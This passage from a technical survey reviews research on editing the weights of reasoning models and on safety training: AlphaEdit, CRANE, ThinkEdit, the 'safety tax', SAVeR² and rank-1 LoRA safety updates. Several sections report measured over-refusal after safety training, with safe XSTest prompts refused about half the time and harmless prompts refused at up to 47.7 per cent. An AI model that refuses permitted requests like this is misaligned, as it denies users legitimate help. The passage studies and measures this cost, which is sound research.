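The score reported for RECT after 10 edits may be too low because of a copying mistake. Almost all of the loss comes from one test set, AMC, where accuracy is listed as falling from 68.7 to 33.02 per cent, and 33.02 is also the score listed for another set, AIME 2024. On the other four sets, RECT's average fell by only 1.6 points. By 100 edits, both ROME and RECT had destroyed the model's mathematical ability.

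AlphaEdit preserved that ability and barely changed the scores on two broader tests, ARC and MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 advanced science questions, accuracy fell from 28.8 to 24.8 per cent after 100 edits, which could be due to chance. ROME also changed the model's internal vectors much more than AlphaEdit did. In layer 30, the match between the ten strongest directions before and after editing fell from 0.94 after 10 ROME edits to 0.13 after 20. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.99 after 100 edits. This supports the earlier suggestion that models fail when edits disrupt the directions they use most.

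A model can reason as well after 100 weight edits as it did before, at least with null-space projection. But fewer than half of AlphaEdit's edits produced the new answer, and its locality score fell from 15.5 to 8.0 over the sequence.

### Edits that break the trace

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied factual edits to models that accept images and reason before answering. Their main test model, Vision-R1, has about seven billion weights and learned to put its reasoning trace and its answer between separate pairs of markers. They compared it with Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which have no built-in reasoning stage.

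Their benchmark, ReasonEdit-Bench, consists of questions from VLKEB, the dataset of pictures and facts on which ScopeEdit had poor locality. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed questions that did not fit their pictures and sorted the rest into 1,623 normal cases and 1,070 conflicts. In a conflict, the picture plainly contradicts the edit. For example, an edit might identify a film as *Primary Colors* when the poster in the picture reads "Apollo 13". People checked 5 per cent of Gemini's output and agreed with over 95 per cent of that sample.

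The researchers mainly use a score called grounded success, which counts an edit as successful only if the answer matches the new fact and a judge model finds that the edited model used that fact in its trace to reach the answer. Teacher forcing can't measure this, because the edited model never writes a trace. In a test of 200 questions on Vision-R1, teacher forcing gave nearly perfect scores, while grounded success was 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower, depending on the method and question type. On LLaVA-1.5, the gap was always under 23 points.

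The table shows Vision-R1's results after single edits. The grounded success columns use a new photograph of the edited subject. The last column gives the share of unrelated picture questions on which the edit affected neither the reasoning trace nor the answer.

| Method | Correct format, per cent | Broken text, per cent | Grounded success, normal | Grounded success, conflict | Unrelated pictures unaffected |
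|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 27.5 | 68.7 | 22.4 | 47.5 |
| LoRA | 0 | 18.5 | 73.4 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| WISE | 0 | 68.0 | 35.8 | 7.2 | 39.2 |
| GRACE | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 99.5 |
| LiveEdit | 53.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 99.5 |
| IKE | 85.5 | 0 | 57.2 | 10.8 | 51.5 |

WISE trains a separate copy of some weights and sends certain prompts to it. LiveEdit adds small trainable modules. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

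#### Lost format

After Vision-R1 was edited with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of its outputs had the required format. Huang and colleagues call this structural collapse. They argue that the edits produce internal vectors that later layers never received while the model was learning the format.

A simpler explanation is that the edits taught the model to skip the trace. The target in VLKEB is a bare name, and training a model to give a name straight after a question also trains it not to reason first. Most outputs after fine-tuning and LoRA weren't broken text, and LoRA still scored 73.4 per cent for grounded success in normal cases. The judge must therefore have counted text outside a properly marked trace as support for the answer.

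The result may not apply to every weight edit, since Huang and colleagues did not test any least-squares methods. Another model's mathematics scores stayed steady after it was edited with AlphaEdit, which suggests that the edits left its reasoning intact.

#### Rejected edits

In conflict cases, the model often described the picture, said in its reasoning that the picture contradicted the new fact, and then gave the answer that matched the picture. Huang and colleagues call this cognitive dissonance. It is easiest to see with IKE, which still lets the model write a normal reasoning trace. IKE's grounded success on Vision-R1 fell from 57.2 per cent in normal cases to 10.8 per cent in conflict cases.

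The researchers blame the model's ability to reason against the edit, and point out that IKE scored 92.3 per cent in conflicts on LLaVA-1.5, which isn't a reasoning model. But Qwen2.5-VL isn't one either, and there IKE scored only 23.7 per cent in normal cases and 6.1 per cent in conflicts, so a model can evidently reject an edited fact without a reasoning trace. Qwen may recognize pictures better than LLaVA and rely less on the prompt.

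Whether this counts as a failure is also debatable. In one conflict case, the picture shows the Central Library of Mexico's national university, but the edit identifies it as Brasenose College, Oxford, so a model that rejects the edit is right. These cases test whether an editor can override a model's own evidence. That ability is useful for correcting mistakes, but also for spreading false information.

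#### Edits tied to one input

GRACE applies a stored edit only when a new input is close enough to the original one. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 91.2 per cent on the original question but only 0.2 per cent on a rewording and 0.3 per cent on a different photograph of the same subject. It did just as badly on Vision-R1. Huang and colleagues call this failure to generalize "shallow internalization". GRACE's excellent locality therefore means little, because the edit rarely affects any input other than the original.

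### Training a model to use retrieved facts

CRANE, the method Huang and colleagues propose, stores new facts in a searchable library instead of changing the model's weights for each edit. If a question includes a picture, CRANE searches the library for a similar picture. Otherwise, it searches the library's text. It then adds the fact it finds to the prompt.

The model does need training once, beforehand, to use these facts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 example traces, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, correct format and the right kind of reasoning. In normal cases, the model earned the reasoning reward by citing the retrieved fact. When the fact conflicted with the picture, it had to acknowledge the picture, use a word such as "however", and commit to the fact. When the fact was irrelevant, the model had to say so.

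| Method on Qwen2.5-VL | Grounded success, normal | Grounded success, conflict | Unrelated text unaffected | Unrelated pictures unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 92.4 | 86.9 | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| IKE | 23.7 | 6.1 | 95.5 | 84.5 |
| CRANE | 90.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 68.1 |

CRANE did best in conflicts, which is what its training rewarded. In normal cases, LoRA did slightly better. But irrelevant facts from CRANE's library affected nearly a third of its answers about unrelated pictures. Making CRANE ignore weak matches raised the share of unaffected answers from 68.1 to 75.4 per cent, but lowered grounded success in normal cases by two points. Reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching the model when to ignore a fact. With fine-tuning alone, the model did just as well in conflicts, but only 50.1 per cent of its answers about unrelated pictures were unaffected.

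A model can use a new fact in its reasoning trace and still give the wrong answer. Some questions required the model to use such a fact as one step in a longer argument. In conflict cases, the trace used the fact 96.9 per cent of the time, but only 40.8 per cent of the final answers were right.

On a different dataset of news and encyclopedia pictures, CRANE answered 69.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent for the untrained model using the same search. When both models received the right fact directly, CRANE scored 87.0 per cent and the untrained model 67.8 per cent. Better retrieval could therefore add up to 17 points to CRANE's score.

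Huang and colleagues chose not to build CRANE on Vision-R1 because that model's existing way of reasoning conflicted with the new training. Their results show that an ordinary model can learn to reason about retrieved facts, but not how to repair edits in a model that already reasons. The experiments also didn't include refusals.

### An edit that lengthens reasoning

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) used a weight edit to change how a model reasons rather than the facts it stores. They found that DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models sometimes wrote very short reasoning traces, and that these traces led to wrong answers unusually often, even on easy problems. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy was about 20 per cent lower when the trace was short.

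The researchers collected a model's reasoning traces for 1,000 school mathematics problems to find out what controlled the traces' length. In each layer, they averaged the internal vectors separately over traces with more than 1,000 tokens and over traces with fewer than 100, then subtracted the short-trace average from the long-trace average. The difference, *v*, points from short reasoning towards long reasoning.

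They first tested this direction by steering. Pushing the vectors along *v* made traces longer in all three models, and pushing them the other way made traces shorter and answers less accurate. With longer traces, the model with eight billion weights gained about 10 points on school problems, but the one with 1.5 billion lost about 10. Longer traces had no clear benefit on the harder problems.

To make the change permanent, Sun and colleagues scored each attention head by how far its average output on short traces pointed opposite to *v*. About 2 per cent of heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored much higher than the rest. The edit changes about 0.1 per cent of the model's weights, removing the short-reasoning direction from these heads' output weights much as GPT-6 Astra's edit removed a direction linked to repetition.

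Average accuracy rose by 2.43 per cent across several mathematics tests, and by 5.44 per cent on answers with short reasoning traces. The overall figure is more reliable, because an edit that lengthens some traces also changes which answers count as short. The second figure may therefore be based on different problems before and after the edit.

The gain is modest, but the edit avoids the main difficulty with factual edits because it acts throughout the reasoning trace and inserts no claim for the model to check and reject. A refusal edit built the same way, such as Steer2Edit, might also remain effective through a long trace, though its tests included no models that reason before answering.

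### What safety training costs a reasoning model

A safety edit for a reasoning model would have to preserve reasoning better than ordinary safety training, which can weaken it severely. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. They tried two sets of replies. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed reasoning trace followed by a refusal, and SafeChain has long traces from another reasoning model.

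| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy, per cent | Harmful answers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model more capable but much less safe. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by about 7 points and left almost a third of its answers harmful.

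Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other models with the same base. DirectRefusal reduced GPQA accuracy by about 15 points in both. SafeChain reduced it by only 1 point in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but the model still gave harmful answers 42.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent before. In LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy by 8 points and did not improve safety.

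DirectRefusal may weaken a model's other abilities so much partly because its reasoning traces are short. A model trained on the same brief trace a thousand times could learn to reason less on every task, and the ThinkEdit results link very short traces to mistakes. The harmful scores also include some mild cases. The paper's example of a harmful question asks what the F-word is in Spanish.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

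Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss of other abilities after safety training to the training text. Other models or people usually write the safe replies, and imitating them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. They therefore have the model rewrite each reasoning trace and reply in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original text.

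They tested this on s1.1-7B with three sets of safety examples. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3 per cent of harmful requests.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
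| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss for two of the three sets and much less for STAR-1. Reasoning was still at least 9 points below its original level for all three sets. In the larger model, s1.1-32B, safety training with DirectRefusal reduced the average from 68.4 to 47.0 per cent with the original text and to 60.1 per cent with the rewritten text. But the rewritten text protected this model less well against jailbreaks, with 82.0 per cent of its answers on WildJailbreak being safe, compared with 91.6 per cent with the original text.

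To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent, and the model's solutions to mathematics problems became more like the original model's. The similarity is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will also write something unlike the original solution. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that rewriting helps.

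The best result came from combining rewriting with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. Reasoning accuracy was 59.2 per cent, slightly above the original model's, and 98.7 per cent of answers were safe. The paper compares this with QLoRA on the original text, which apparently had no effect on safety. That run's three jailbreak and refusal scores were identical to the original model's, so it may have failed to train properly. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much the rewriting contributed.

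The training also caused serious over-refusal. s1.1-7B refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest before training, but about half of them after training on the original DirectRefusal text. Training on only ten examples made 89.3 per cent of its answers to harmful requests safe, but caused about as much over-refusal as training on 1,000. Evidently, it is easy to teach even a model that had been giving mostly harmful answers to refuse, but harder to teach it when not to.

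### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason safely and scored the reasoning trace and the answer separately. After a short round of fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning to reward four things: a trace that assessed whether the request was harmful, no harmful content in the trace or the answer, agreement between the two, and an answer that offered something useful. GPT-4o graded the results.

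To protect reasoning, each training step also includes mathematics, code and other problems. The method computes one gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − min(0, *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ) *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²

Suppose *g*ᵣ is (1, 0) and *g*ₛ is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the method changes *g*ₛ to (0, 2), which no longer works against reasoning. If *g*ₛ were (1, 2), the dot product would be positive and the method would leave *g*ₛ unchanged. By contrast, NSPO and OGPSA remove any part of a safety step that lies in a protected direction, even if that part would help the protected ability. This method's protection, like OGPSA's, is exact only for very small steps.

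The table compares SAVeR² with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, which here used a single reward for safety. The scores come from the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark.

| Training | 7 billion weights: trace | 7 billion: answer | 14 billion weights: trace | 14 billion: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 71.8 | 38.4 | 85.1 |
| PPO | 46.0 | 97.4 | 12.3 | 98.3 |
| GRPO | 27.3 | 98.8 | 40.9 | 99.9 |
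| SAVeR² | 77.9 | 98.9 | 76.3 | 99.8 |

All three methods made nearly every answer safe, so a test that scored only answers would have rated them about equally. But only SAVeR² also made most traces safe. PPO made the larger model's traces much less safe while its answers improved. SAVeR² also raised the trace score of DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights, from 38.0 to 73.0. It did less for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, whose trace score reached only 30.6.

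General abilities hardly changed. The average over mathematics, programming and general knowledge went from 65.5 to 64.8 in the model with seven billion weights and from 73.4 to 73.8 in the one with 14 billion. It is less certain that the gradient projection is the reason. Without it, the smaller model scored 90.6 per cent on MATH-500 instead of 93.1, a difference that could be due to chance with only 500 problems. GRPO and PPO reduced that model's average by only about 4 points, far less than the models in the previous two studies lost from fine-tuning on refusals. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on refusals, rather than from the projection.

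Sun and colleagues largely avoided a loss of reasoning, but over-refusal increased sharply. Averaged over three tests, the smaller model originally refused 4.7 per cent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. After SAVeR² it refused 22.3 per cent, and without special training on harmless prompts it refused 47.7 per cent.

### A very small safety update

SAVeR² trains the whole model, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) made a change much closer to an edit in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They fine-tuned three of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models on DirectRefusal, using rank-1 LoRA updates in the feed-forward layers. This made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models, with slight drops in a few cases.

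They argue that refusal needs a change in only a few directions, while full fine-tuning changes many more and disturbs reasoning along the way. In the model with 14 billion weights, the changes from full fine-tuning had an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The researchers also analysed a simplified linear model, in which the loss of the original ability grows roughly as

(rank of the update − rank the new task needs) / (number of dimensions the original ability uses)

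If this account is right, LoRA should best protect abilities that use many dimensions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a result consistent with this. When they gave the same safety training to an ordinary model and measured how well it followed instructions, LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off.

This update would be hard for a safety edit to beat, but its tests were limited. The researchers left out jailbreaks, which they considered outside the purpose of safety training, and gave each response a single safety verdict instead of scoring the reasoning trace and the answer separately. Full fine-tuning with DirectRefusal also made s1.1-7B refuse half of XSTest's safe prompts, so a LoRA version needs to be tested on those prompts too.

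The researchers also looked for the smallest update that worked. Changing 16 middle layers was often enough, while changing early or late layers gave worse results. Within each feed-forward layer, the best matrix to change was the up-projection, which helps compute the key. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 correction to this matrix in 16 layers would have about 295,000 trainable numbers. Changing only the layer's last matrix gave a worse balance between safety and reasoning. DINM, EVA and AlphaEdit all edit that last matrix, so it may be the wrong place for a refusal edit in a reasoning model.
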